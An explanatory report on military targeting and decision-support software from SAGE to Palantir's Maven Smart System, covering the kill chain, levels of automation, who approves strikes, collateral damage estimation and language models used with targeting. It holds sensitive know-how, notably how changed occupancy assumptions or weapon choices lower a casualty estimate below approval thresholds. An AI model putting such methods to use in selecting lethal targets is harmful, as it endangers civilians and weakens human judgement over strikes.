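# Battlefield intelligence and decision-support software since the 1990s, and human authority over targeting

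## What do these systems do, and what is the final decision?

A military decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses information, or recommends actions, for a person who decides. Since the 1990s armed forces have used such systems to merge intelligence reports, plan strikes, estimate civilian harm, and recommend targets and weapons. The United States has done much of this work, and Israel, Ukraine, Russia, China, Britain and NATO have systems of their own. US forces now use the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, to view merged intelligence, manage targets and assign weapons. A person has still approved most strikes on people and ground targets. The significance of that approval depends on how much of the work the software has done before a person is asked to approve, and on which act counts as the decision.

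Commanders use the software to map enemy units, compare courses of action, judge how likely a scenario is and calculate a weapon's probable effects, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang describe in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024). Older systems follow rules that programmers wrote. For example, they compute an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and the same inputs always produce the same answer. Newer systems use machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in large data sets, and even specialists often struggle to trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues have a reservation about the word "support", because software meant to help a person decide can also reduce that person's role in the decision.

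### From reports to targets

The work starts with intelligence fusion, which combines reports from different sensors and sources into one account of what is where. A radar echo, an intercepted radio call and a satellite photograph may all relate to the same lorry. Fusion software compares their times, places and signatures, and either joins them into one track or keeps them apart. The result goes onto a shared battlefield map that US forces call the common operational picture. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, information from weapons systems, and even from munitions, can feed this picture alongside reports from dedicated reconnaissance aircraft. Any mistakes in the map affect everyone who works from it.

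An object on the map becomes a target when someone considers attacking it or acting on it in another way. Under the American definition, it must also perform a function for the enemy. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, defines targets more broadly, covering any area, structure, object, person or group on which lethal or non-lethal means could have a psychological or physical effect. The United States entered a reservation so that its forces could follow their own doctrine in coalition operations.

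Armed forces distinguish between deliberate and dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting means planning strikes in advance against targets that staff have studied and commanders have approved. In an air campaign, the plan is an air tasking order, which assigns aircraft and weapons, usually for 24 hours. Staff need 72 to 96 hours to prepare one, so about five orders are at different stages at any time. Dynamic targeting deals with targets found, or found again, too late for that schedule, and a strike may have to follow within minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine that all the US services share, makes timing the main difference between the two. An earlier edition introduced the two names in place of "planned" and "immediate". The U.S. Air Force warns its officers against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with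 mobile ones, since planners can often schedule attacks on mobile targets.

At either speed, commanders work under rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom units may use force, and who must approve it. The target engagement authority is the person who has the power to approve an attack on a given target. Officers also use the phrase for the power itself.

### Four stages of automation

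"Automated" is too coarse a word for comparing systems as different as a mapping tool and a missile battery. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages. Applied to targeting, they look like this:

- Acquiring information: pointing sensors and recording what they pick up.
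- Analysing it: merging reports, identifying objects, predicting where they will go.
- Selecting a decision: choosing a target, a weapon and a time, or choosing not to attack.
- Carrying it out: sending the order, releasing the weapon and guiding it.

Engineers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A drone may have a camera that follows a vehicle by itself and a missile that only its crew can release. One can therefore ask of any system how far software has taken over each of the four stages. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. An analyst who used to watch hours of video may now spend the shift accepting or rejecting a list of detections, which requires a different skill.

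An older and finer scale, published by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, divides the stage of selecting a decision into ten levels. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 5, the computer picks one course of action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, the computer acts unless a person stops it in time. At level 10, it acts without consulting or informing anyone.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agreed with their colleague David Kaber that models of this kind may not describe what operators of complex systems do, so their predictions may not match what is observed. This counts against using the four stages to forecast how well a crew will perform, but it is a much weaker objection to using them to record which person or machine does each part of the job.

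Computers and people were already dividing such work between them well before the 1990s. In 1958 the US Air Force opened the first centre of SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, whose computers turned radar reports into tracks of approaching aircraft. Operators selected tracks on their screens and assigned fighters to them, and the computer could then steer the fighters towards the intercept. During the Vietnam War, in Operation Igloo White, American aircraft dropped acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. Computers in Thailand processed the signals, and analysts there estimated where the lorries would be and passed on the positions for air strikes. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed so many lorries that the CIA heavily discounted its figures. In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Assault Breaker, which combined an airborne radar, a ground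 station and missiles with guided submunitions to attack Soviet armour far behind the front. It never entered service as a single system, but its radar work led to the JSTARS surveillance aircraft. In these projects, computers took over much of the acquiring and analysing of information and some of the carrying out of decisions, while people still did most of the selecting.

### One missile launcher, six steps

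US forces use a six-step targeting cycle, often called the kill chain, against targets such as a lorry whose crew plan to fire a ballistic missile and drive away within the hour. The steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff place them inside a longer planning process that begins with the commander's objectives, so a good deal of guidance exists before anyone sees the lorry.

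To find a mobile launcher, a radar aircraft watches roads that analysts had marked as likely hiding areas. Software can pick a moving vehicle out of the clutter, compare its outline with known launchers and move it up an analyst's queue. The analyst judges whether the detection meets the commander's criteria. If it does not, the analyst may discard it, keep looking, or enter it on the no-strike list, the database of protected places such as hospitals and schools. If it does, the analyst may pass it to the planners for another day or put it forward for an immediate strike. Putting it forward is called nomination and happens before anyone decides to attack.

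Fixing the launcher means confirming what it is and locating it precisely enough for a weapon to hit it. Software correlates the radar track with a drone's camera images, computes coordinates and helps to estimate how long the lorry will stay in reach. An officer decides whether the drone can leave its other work. Someone must also accept the positive identification, the finding that the lorry is a launcher and not, say, a fuel tanker. The U.S. Air Force calls that finding crucial to having a valid target. It is made during analysis, and a commander who later approves the strike usually relies on it rather than making a new one.

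Tracking is the step that software can do with the least human help. It follows the lorry from frame to frame, passes it from one sensor to another and plots its route. When there are too few sensors for every target, people decide which targets keep theirs. If the lorry disappears under a bridge, the staff may have to fix it again, or even find it again, because the vehicle that comes out may be a different one.

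The fourth step, confusingly called "target", is often the longest. Software can check the launcher's position against the no-strike list, show which aircraft are within range with their fuel and munitions, produce a collateral damage estimate (a forecast of civilian harm) and draft a recommendation. Operations staff validate the target by checking that it serves the commander's objectives and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. They then put one or more options to the target engagement authority, who approves or refuses. The phrase "final decision" usually refers to this choice, the last point at which someone with the power to refuse considers the attack as a whole. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list the approval as a product of this step, before the order to fire.

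In the engage step, the staff send the order to the chosen aircraft. Software can deliver the coordinates straight to the weapon and guide it after release. The crew must receive and understand the order, and identification continues up to and during the strike in case something has changed. The approval is therefore final only if nothing new comes up in the minutes after it. For example, a pilot might see a bus stop beside the launcher that the approving officer didn't know about.

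After the strike, sensors image the site again. Software can compare images from before and after, and an analyst judges whether the launcher is out of action and may recommend another attack. If a miss is confirmed, a commander may authorise one based on the target's priority and the weapons available. A second strike therefore requires another decision about approval, made under more time pressure and about a scene that the first strike has changed.

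When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, its crew may go through the first five steps almost at once, with much shorter coordination and approval.

### Who decides

People who speak of "the decision to strike" may have any of four acts in mind.

| Act | What it settles | Who usually does it in US forces |
|---|---|---|
| Nominating | Whether to treat this object as a target | Analysts, and the staffs of air, land and sea commanders |
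| Validating | Whether it meets the commander's criteria, the law and the rules of engagement | Operations staff, with advice from military lawyers |
| Approving | Whether forces may attack it | The target engagement authority |
| Firing | Whether to release the weapon on what is there now | The aircrew or weapon crew |

For planned targets, approval and engagement can be days apart. The joint commander approves, amends or rejects a whole list, and the air commander then passes engagement authority to the crews who fly the missions. A commander who approves a list has judged a plan and perhaps a summary of each target, and may never look at a particular building. For dynamic targets, the U.S. Air Force wants engagement authority to go to whichever command post has the best information and can talk directly to the weapon's operators. The air commander may delegate it to the chief of the operations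 floor. For certain sensitive targets, the authority rests with someone above the joint commander, and where the expected civilian harm exceeds a set threshold, the case goes to the secretary of defense or the president.

Governments move the authority to approve strikes to higher or lower ranks as their politics and wars change. For drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, commanders needed approval from seven decision-makers, including the president, according to a leaked classified study that CBS News described. In the war against the Islamic State, the head of US Central Command at first had to decide how much risk was acceptable in strikes that might kill civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reported that the coalition later let the task force commander or his deputy decide. In March 2025 an unnamed defence official told the Air Force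 Times (2025) that senior officers could now strike people and groups officially designated as terrorists without asking the White House. The official said this was partly because responses to fleeting targets had been slow.

It can be hard to say who decided on a strike, even afterwards. On 2 September 2025 US forces attacked a suspected drug boat near Venezuela, then struck again and killed survivors. Justin McIntosh, a guest on ChinaTalk's podcast *Second Breakfast*, said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had been the target engagement authority, a role that generally falls to a task force commander or someone that commander designates. The programme argued that having a secretary in that role breaks the impartial review of a strike. Hegseth said he had meant to be "the one to make the call" on the campaign's first strikes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). According to the White House,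 Hegseth authorised Admiral Frank Bradley to conduct the strikes and Bradley directed the engagement (Axios, *White House defends Hegseth and second strike on boat near Venezuela*, 2025). Both statements can be true, because authorising an operation and directing an attack within it are different acts, but they leave it unclear whose judgement covered the second strike.

### In the loop, on the loop, autonomous

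Officers and engineers use the image of a loop to describe the person's role in the last two stages, selecting and carrying out. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself unless a supervising person stops it. These are neighbouring steps on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but only the second allows an attack to go ahead if the person does nothing.

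An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A weapon with a human "on the loop" fits this definition because its supervisor can prevent an attack but does not have to start one. A human is "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene after activation. The news outlet Anews explains that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. With a remotely operated drone, by contrast, the operator may do all the targeting. A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence, using only a sensor and a fixed description of the target.

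None of these terms covers acquiring and analysing information. An officer can be in the loop, with full power to refuse the strike on the launcher, even when software has chosen where the radar looked, matched the outline, ranked this lorry above forty others, picked the aircraft and drafted the recommendation. The time left and whether the drone's picture is on the screen beside the recommendation partly determine whether the officer would notice if the lorry were a fuel tanker, or would show automation bias and accept the software's advice unchecked.

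## What changed with drones and time-sensitive targets after 2001?

In the 1991 Gulf War, US forces spent several hours hunting each mobile Scud missile launcher, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File* (2003). Pedersen, Van Zandt and colleagues report in *Decision Support System Engineering for Time Critical Targeting* that such a launcher is usually exposed for less than an hour and a half. By March 2003, the US Air Force wanted to hit such targets in under ten minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain*. Drones helped find and track targets because they could circle for many hours and send live video to several headquarters at once, and approval then became the slow step.

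*Command in Air War* (Kometer, 2005) reconstructs an incident from the second night of the war in Afghanistan, in October 2001, when a CIA Predator drone followed a convoy thought to be carrying the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, watched the video in Florida, while air commanders watched in Saudi Arabia and CIA analysts watched in Virginia. The air commanders had fighters 20 miles away and were trying to reach Franks for permission to bomb when they saw a vehicle blow up. Franks had told the drone's operators to fire a missile. The survivors fled to a building, and Franks telephoned Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for permission to bomb it because he expected a high risk to civilians. The air commanders had the same video as Franks but no authority to act on it. Colonel Jeffrey Hodges, who ran the air staff's cell for urgent targets, said that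 getting permission from Franks's command was the biggest hurdle his team faced.

### The targeting cell of 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, Franks drew up a matrix that set out who could approve each class of urgent target and how certain staff had to be of its identity first. Many of these decisions went to the air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley. For Scuds, Moseley delegated his authority to the chief of the time-sensitive targeting cell, which worked in the air operations centre at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia.

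Hodges ran the cell, with a Royal Air Force officer, Wing Commander Bryan Trace, as an assistant chief. Orban, in *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, put the team at 25 people on any given day, from all the US services and from allied forces. They included attack coordinators, who matched aircraft to targets, and targeting specialists, who worked on aim points and coordinates. Army and Navy liaison officers could offer missiles instead of aircraft. The whole operations centre had 1,966 people, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003). Later comparisons of "the cell" with a 20-person team use a figure close to the total for the whole centre.

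The cell's main tool was an application inside the Automated Deep Operations Coordination System, or ADOCS. US forces in Korea had used ADOCS on a small scale, and DARPA sponsored its further development in the late 1990s. It drew on the databases behind the common operational picture and the air tasking order. Each urgent target had a row in a table, with the latest time for a strike, the status of its identification and collateral damage estimate, and a block for each headquarters that had to agree. Anyone with access to the US military's secret-level network could open the table, so officers in different countries could coordinate without meeting.

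Kometer used interviews and a 2004 exercise, in which Trace ran a similar team, to reconstruct how the cell processed a target. Trace watched ten or eleven chat rooms for intelligence that might point to a target. He checked each piece against the commander's daily guidance and typed the promising ones into ADOCS. Two attack coordinators then searched a chart of the day's missions for a nearby aircraft with a suitable weapon and a less important job. While they redirected it, colleagues measured exact coordinates, looked for a second sensor to confirm the identification and prepared the collateral damage estimate. Once every block was green and the target was approved, someone typed a message to a colleague, who relayed it to a radar aircraft, whose crew radioed the pilots. In the exercise this relay often took several minutes, and once it took 20.

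The software showed everyone the state of each target, but people still connected most of the information themselves. Staff cut and pasted text from one ADOCS tab to another, and when a message was unclear, they walked across the room and asked.

How long a strike took depended heavily on who had to approve it and where the aircraft were. When the CIA reported on the eve of the war that Saddam Hussein was at a farm outside Baghdad, it took six and a half hours to gather the decision-makers, decide and drop the bombs. President Bush made the decision, which also meant rewriting the war plan, and the aircraft were still on the ground. On 7 April, bombs fell 45 minutes after another tip that Saddam was in the Mansur district of Baghdad. A B-1 bomber was already in the air, and Franks was the highest officer who had to agree. Orban quoted the cell's operations director as saying that special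 forces in trouble had received support within two or three minutes.

The U.S. Air Force counted 156 missions against time-sensitive targets and 686 against other dynamic targets. It defined time-sensitive targets as leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. The cell also helped many aircraft that had taken off without an assigned target. By Hodges's count, it directed more than 2,100 attacks in all in the first 21 days. That was a small part of an air campaign that struck almost 20,000 aim points in a month.

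The cell was much better at starting strikes than at assessing their results. Moseley's assessment staff couldn't keep up, so they assumed that precision weapons had probably hit and recorded results on that basis. "I never received adequate, timely feedback," Moseley said after the war. Software and delegation had shortened the steps leading up to an attack, but assessment remained about as slow as before.

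### Estimating civilian harm

The cell also had to produce a collateral damage estimate quickly for urgent strikes. The estimate depends on the weapon, its fuse, the aim point, the direction of attack, the buildings nearby and the number of people likely to be in them. A bigger warhead throws blast and fragments further. With a delayed fuse, the bomb explodes after it has penetrated the target, which contains some of the blast and fragments. Moving the aim point to the far end of a building can take a neighbouring house out of range.

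Planners had long drawn a circle around the aim point and looked for anything protected inside it. By 2003 they also had a program called FAST-CD (Fast Assessment Strike Tool – Collateral Damage), which drew an irregular blob shaped by the type of bomb and how it arrived. Officers nicknamed the blob "bugsplat" because it looked like a squashed insect. It was more useful than a circle because planners could turn it away from a school by changing the aircraft's approach.

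The US method later settled into five levels of analysis. Staff stop at the first level that gives a low risk, and go on to the next if it doesn't:

- Level 1 checks that the target is valid and looks for protected or civilian objects within a wide hazard distance.
- Level 2 takes account of the target's size and of broad classes of weapon, such as guided and unguided bombs.
- Level 3 looks at particular warheads and fuses.
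- Level 4 adds the construction of the neighbouring buildings and tighter limits on how the crew may deliver the weapon.
- Level 5 estimates casualties, when staff can't find a way to keep civilians out of the hazard area.

At the fifth level analysts use tables of how many people different kinds of building hold by day and by night. In simplified form, the calculation for each building is:

expected casualties = people per unit of floor area × floor area affected × casualty factor

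The casualty factor is the share of people in that area whom the weapon would probably kill or injure. The estimate for the strike is the sum of the estimated casualties for each building.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) set policy for both collateral damage estimates and the no-strike list, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) later revised it. Training also became more formal. In 2003, the sergeant in charge of the estimates said the only training available was on the job, Stutz (2003) reported in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*. Analysts now take a five-day course, according to a syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026).

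### How the estimate sets the rank of the approver

Human Rights Watch wrote that in the 2003 Iraq war Rumsfeld reportedly had to personally authorise every target with an estimate above 30 civilian casualties. "Casualties" can include the wounded, though people often retell the rule as 30 deaths. Stutz's official account, published during the war, confirms that high estimates could go as far as the defense secretary but gives no number. A senior officer at US Central Command told Human Rights Watch that staff had begun with more than 11,000 aim points and ended with a list of 24 to 28 targets whose estimates stayed high. They briefed that list up to President Bush, and US forces struck 20 of the targets.

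A witness told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that Air Marshal Brian Burridge, the commander of the British contingent, had the same delegated authority over collateral damage as the US defense secretary. The threshold of 30 therefore did not always require a politician's approval. An estimate that sent an American strike to the defense secretary could need only a serving officer's approval if the strike was British.

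A Pentagon briefing from March 2003, *Targeting and Collateral Damage*, shows how planners could lower an estimate of collateral damage. In its example, a military headquarters stands next to civilian housing. With the first choice of weapon, the housing is inside the area of effects and the risk is high. Using a smaller weapon, changing the fuse and moving the aim point reduce the risk to low.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects approval. Suppose a large bomb would affect 2,400 square metres of flats, with three people per 100 square metres at night, and would kill or injure half of them. It would put 72 people at risk, with an estimated 36 casualties. Under the reported rule, the defense secretary would have to approve the strike. A smaller bomb with a delayed fuse, aimed at the far wing of the headquarters, would affect 400 square metres of flats. The estimate would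 fall to six casualties, and a commander in the region could approve the strike.

The threshold gives planners a good reason to look for a less destructive weapon, since approval comes faster for strikes below it. Whether a strike falls below it also depends heavily on the assumed number of occupants. If an analyst assumes two people per 100 square metres instead of three, the large bomb's estimate drops from 36 to 24 and the strike no longer needs the secretary's approval, even though the number of people in the flats hasn't changed.

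### What the estimate leaves out

The method counts people whose presence planners can predict. It doesn't cover someone who walks or drives past at the wrong moment or allow for a weapon that misses, and it can't reliably forecast secondary explosions from ammunition stored in the target. The Pentagon briefing acknowledged that malfunctions, human error and the confusion of war also kill civilians.

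The larger weakness is that every calculation starts from a target that someone has already identified and located, and an accurate blast estimate does little to protect civilians if the location is wrong. In 2003 US forces tracked some Iraqi leaders through their satellite phones, whose positions were accurate only to within 100 metres. Human Rights Watch pointed out that a caller could have been anywhere in an area of about 31,400 square metres. A Defense Department source also told the organisation that staff had not made adequate estimates for all the strikes on leaders, because they thought there was no time. US forces launched 50 such strikes and killed none of the intended people. In the four that Human Rights Watch investigated, 42 civilians died.

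The same investigators found that the process had mostly worked well for targets planned in advance, and that most of the bombing they examined did little harm to civilians. The evidence from 2003 therefore points to haste and poor intelligence more than to errors in the model's physics. Mistaken identity remained a separate problem, as the later American strikes at Uruzgan and Kunduz in Afghanistan showed.

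US doctrine dropped the fixed casualty cut-off in 2018. Sarah Holewinski, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. Others have argued for recalibrating the method against the results of real strikes, in case it systematically underestimates casualties. The Defense Department says it already updates the method routinely with data on weapons and strikes.

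### More video than analysts could watch

Drones came under existing rules. In a letter that Manes (2010) submitted to a court, a Defense Department lawyer wrote that the military generally treats weapons fired by drones identically to those fired by other aircraft. But drones gave crews more time over the target. A crew could watch a house for days to learn who lived there, and look for passers-by just before a strike. This covers part of what the estimate misses, but it required someone to watch the screen.

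In the month-long air campaign of 2003, coalition aircraft recorded 3,200 hours of video, equal to four or five cameras running day and night. For the first time in combat, four Predators flew at once. A single larger drone, the Global Hawk, produced more radar and infrared data than its analysts could handle, according to Kometer.

By 2009, Air Force drones over Iraq and Afghanistan were collecting about 24 years' worth of video annually, The New York Times reported. That is roughly 17,000 hours a month, more than five times the rate of the 2003 campaign. General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in 2010 that the video from one drone required 19 analysts. A drone with a planned sensor that could film a whole town would require about 2,000. Some drones recorded around the clock and nobody reviewed any of the footage, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System,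 and What Does It Do?*.

Hiring more analysts could not close a gap of that size. Software at the time could stabilize images, tag them with coordinates and store them for later searches, but a person had to judge whether a figure beside the road was carrying a shovel or a rifle. Commanders therefore assigned analysts to the operations they thought most urgent, and much of the other footage went unwatched.

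### The dispute over DCGS-A and Palantir

Analysts working with text, maps and intercepts had to deal with reports held in many separate databases. The US Army tried to solve this with the Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A), a multibillion-dollar programme meant to let intelligence staff search, link and map material from all the Army's sources. Palantir sold a commercial product that did part of this job, letting an analyst pull up a name and see the phones, vehicles, meetings and bombings connected with it.

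Some units in Afghanistan preferred Palantir's software to the Army's DCGS-A because it was easier to learn and crashed less. In July 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, the senior intelligence officer there, sent the Pentagon an urgent request for a better analytical tool and said lives were being lost without one. In 2012 an Army test report recommended more Palantir servers for Afghanistan. The Army then withdrew the report and issued a version without the recommendation, which angered several members of Congress. That year Army testers also judged a new version of DCGS-A to be neither effective nor suitable for operations.

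Army leaders replied that the comparison was unfair. DCGS-A also had to receive data directly from sensors, handle weather and terrain, and exchange information with the other services. Palantir's product covered a narrower set of tasks and, they said, made it hard to share data with other systems. These were reasonable objections to replacing the whole programme with one product, but they did not address soldiers' complaint that DCGS-A was too difficult to use under pressure.

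In 2016 the Army planned to have a contractor develop the next version, and Palantir protested that the law required the Army to consider commercial products first. The Government Accountability Office, the auditor that hears such protests, rejected the complaint in May. In October the US Court of Federal Claims ruled for Palantir and barred the Army from awarding the contract until it had properly examined what was on the market. Palantir won the work in 2019.

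With both products, analysts still had to decide what a connection meant and do a good deal of clerical work. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel who later founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, told an interviewer that before Maven, analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. He was speaking from memory and had an interest in promoting Maven as a successor, but his figures are consistent with the cutting and pasting that Kometer saw.

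### What software did by 2016

For US strikes on people and ground targets, the four stages of work divided roughly as follows.

| Stage | Mostly software | Mostly people |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Flying set routes, keeping a camera on a moving vehicle, storing video | Deciding where sensors should look |
| Analysing it | Plotting radar tracks, searching databases, computing weapon effects | Watching video, identifying objects and people |
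| Selecting a decision | Listing aircraft in range, comparing weapons | Choosing the target and weapon, approving the strike |
| Carrying it out | Passing on coordinates, guiding the weapon | Giving the order, releasing the weapon |

Engineers had tried to automate more of the selecting stage before the Iraq war. Pedersen and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE described a program that weighed the value of each target, the chance of destroying it and the risk to the aircraft, then recommended which weapon to use on which target. Commanders had to put a number on the value of every target and aircraft, which they did not normally do. The program also required data on how effective each weapon was, but the air database often listed an aircraft's weapon only as "best available". The people such aids could help most often rejected them, especially when a recommendation went against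 their intuition.

Carrying out targeting decisions was easier to automate than making them, because it mostly meant moving a few facts from one machine to another. In 2002 Mike Butler, a MITRE engineer, needed to send target coordinates to fighter crews over northern Iraq. He reduced the message to what, where, when and how accurate, and built a working translator in 30 days for $25,000. By the end of a 2004 exercise, 54 systems had similar translators. Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson, the exercise's air commander, said, "None of the machines are making decisions."

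## What did machine learning add, from Project Maven to the war with Iran?

In 2016 US analysts still had to watch drone video themselves. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, approved a small Pentagon team, soon known as Project Maven, to use machine-learning software to analyze some of the video. Over the next nine years the team's work grew into the Maven Smart System (MSS), a platform staff can use to take a target from first detection to the order to fire, and then to check the result, though people still approve the strikes. Much less is public about how often the software is wrong than about what it does.

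The idea came from Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021. To persuade Work, a colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a chosen object appeared. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) takes this story from a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

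Engineers train an object-detection model on thousands of images in which annotators have marked the vehicles, buildings and people. The model then draws boxes on new images and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Operators see only the boxes that score above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off shows them more of the real vehicles but also more false detections, such as bushes labelled as vehicles.

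Robert Work wanted software in the field by the end of 2017, and the team sent it to US special operations forces in Somalia. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. The model processed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and it marked far more than the analysts cared about, so they disconnected it. Maven then sent a drone-video specialist to work beside them and adjust details such as the shape of the marker, since a filled blob could hide a weapon on someone's shoulder. During a live raid, the software marked a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, and some sceptics changed their minds. In 2018, Maven's software reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan.

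The Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War* described Maven's aim as automating the processing of video that there were too few analysts to handle, and officials said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. Manson concluded from her interviews that Maven had been intended for targeting. Work told her he had always wanted AI for the sake of autonomy, including software that would identify targets and pair them with weapons.

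### Google leaves and Palantir arrives

Google's cloud division supplied recognition models, and Cukor hoped it would also build the display, a sort of Google Earth for war. In 2018 Google employees discovered the contract and protested. The company decided not to renew it and promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, a promise it dropped less than seven years later. Its models continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another firm then maintained them until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped the work.

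Cukor turned to Palantir, whose software he had used in Afghanistan. At first the company didn't want to build only a display, because it saw data analysis as its real business. Over about six months it developed a pilot in competition with other firms, some of which dropped out. Critics accused Cukor of favouring Palantir. He denies it, and Manson understands that nobody upheld the accusation.

The pilot became MSS, and from 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a formation that deploys at short notice, developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes one in which software picked out a target in satellite images, soldiers confirmed that it was the decommissioned tank they were looking for, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. *Beyond Targeting*, a study by Mikolic-Torreira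 and Probasco (2026) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that that first experiment did not go especially well. Engineers sat beside the soldiers and revised the software in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise.

The corps took MSS to Europe when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The recognition models were not ready for snow or tanks. Staff collected new satellite images, including some of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv, and asked technology companies to retrain the models overnight, as Manson recounts in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. By May the corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest", a phrase that avoided saying the United States was choosing targets. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

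### From a detection to a fire order

MSS begins with data that US forces already collect. According to CSIS, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to MSS in 2024. The system can show drone and satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, written reports and the positions of friendly units on a single map. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to work across eight or nine systems and move detections between them by hand.

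Recognition models search the images for military equipment and can also pick out changes, such as a build-up of vehicles at a base that had looked empty. Possible targets appear on the map in yellow, while friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike areas appear in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The blue outlines depend on the no-strike list, so a clinic that nobody has entered on it looks like any other building.

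An analyst then reviews the label, and accepts it if the box surrounds a rocket launcher or can reject it if the box surrounds a crane. This corresponds to the step in the older targeting cycle where a person confirms the identification. Later users of the map will see the launcher as something a colleague has already checked.

Stanley showed in a public demonstration that an analyst can turn an accepted detection into a workflow entry with a few clicks. The entry passes from intelligence analysts to the people who choose targets, then to the firing unit, and back to analysts after the strike. The shared table of 2003 served the same purpose, but staff had to fill it in by hand. MSS users can also rearrange the workflow, for instance to run two checks in parallel.

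For each target in the workflow, the software proposes and ranks aircraft, guns or missiles that could strike it. Users can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, which are simpler criteria than the target values that MITRE's earlier program required. The target engagement authority decides whether to strike at all.

After a person approves a target, MSS can send its details and the fire order directly to the Army and Marine Corps' artillery control system, without the relay of people that Kometer described. Staff then watch the strike through the same feeds and store their damage assessments in MSS. Assessment, the step that lagged furthest behind in 2003, now appears on the same screen as the other steps, although a quick picture of a hole in a roof doesn't show who was inside.

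Manson asked the people building MSS where humans took part in a decision that could end in a lethal strike, and they counted six points. In 2023 and 2024, when the count was made, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the decision to strike. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that many viewers of Stanley's demonstration concluded that AI was running the war (*DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). The official said that it was not, and called the video an extended commercial for Palantir.

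### What language models add

Recognition models label objects in images. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, can answer questions, summarise reports and draft plans. Palantir connects these language models to MSS through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. For most of the time since November 2024, the model on classified networks was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses later put Claude's continued use in doubt.

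Most of what is public about these functions comes from Palantir. In a 2023 demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about enemy forces in ordinary English, received several courses of action and used the same screen to move parts of a plan forward. The scenario was invented and illustrated functions that Palantir was still planning. In March 2026 the company published examples in which assistants answered questions about drone detections and suggested next steps. Unpublished company documents that CSIS reviewed describe tools for questioning uploaded documents, building specialised assistants and working out which intelligence the United States may share with an ally. These sources show what Palantir offers, which may differ from what officers rely on during a war.

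Accounts of actual use are less detailed. Manson has reported that US forces used Claude with MSS against Iran. She told Bateman that language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding the targets in images. Sean Batir, Maven's former chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told her that the models can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. He didn't tie these abilities to a particular operation. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that, according to defence officials, MSS processes about 6 million pages of text a day. The figure doesn't separate reading by language models from ordinary searching and sorting.

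Language models also change what a reviewer has to check. An analyst can check a box that software has drawn around a lorry by looking at the image, but checking a generated paragraph about an enemy brigade's intentions requires going back to the source reports, which can take up much of the time the paragraph saved.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known measure of MSS comes from another CSET study, Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). She wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of the 2003 time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. Officials and researchers have repeated the comparison since, sometimes as "20 do the work of 2,000".

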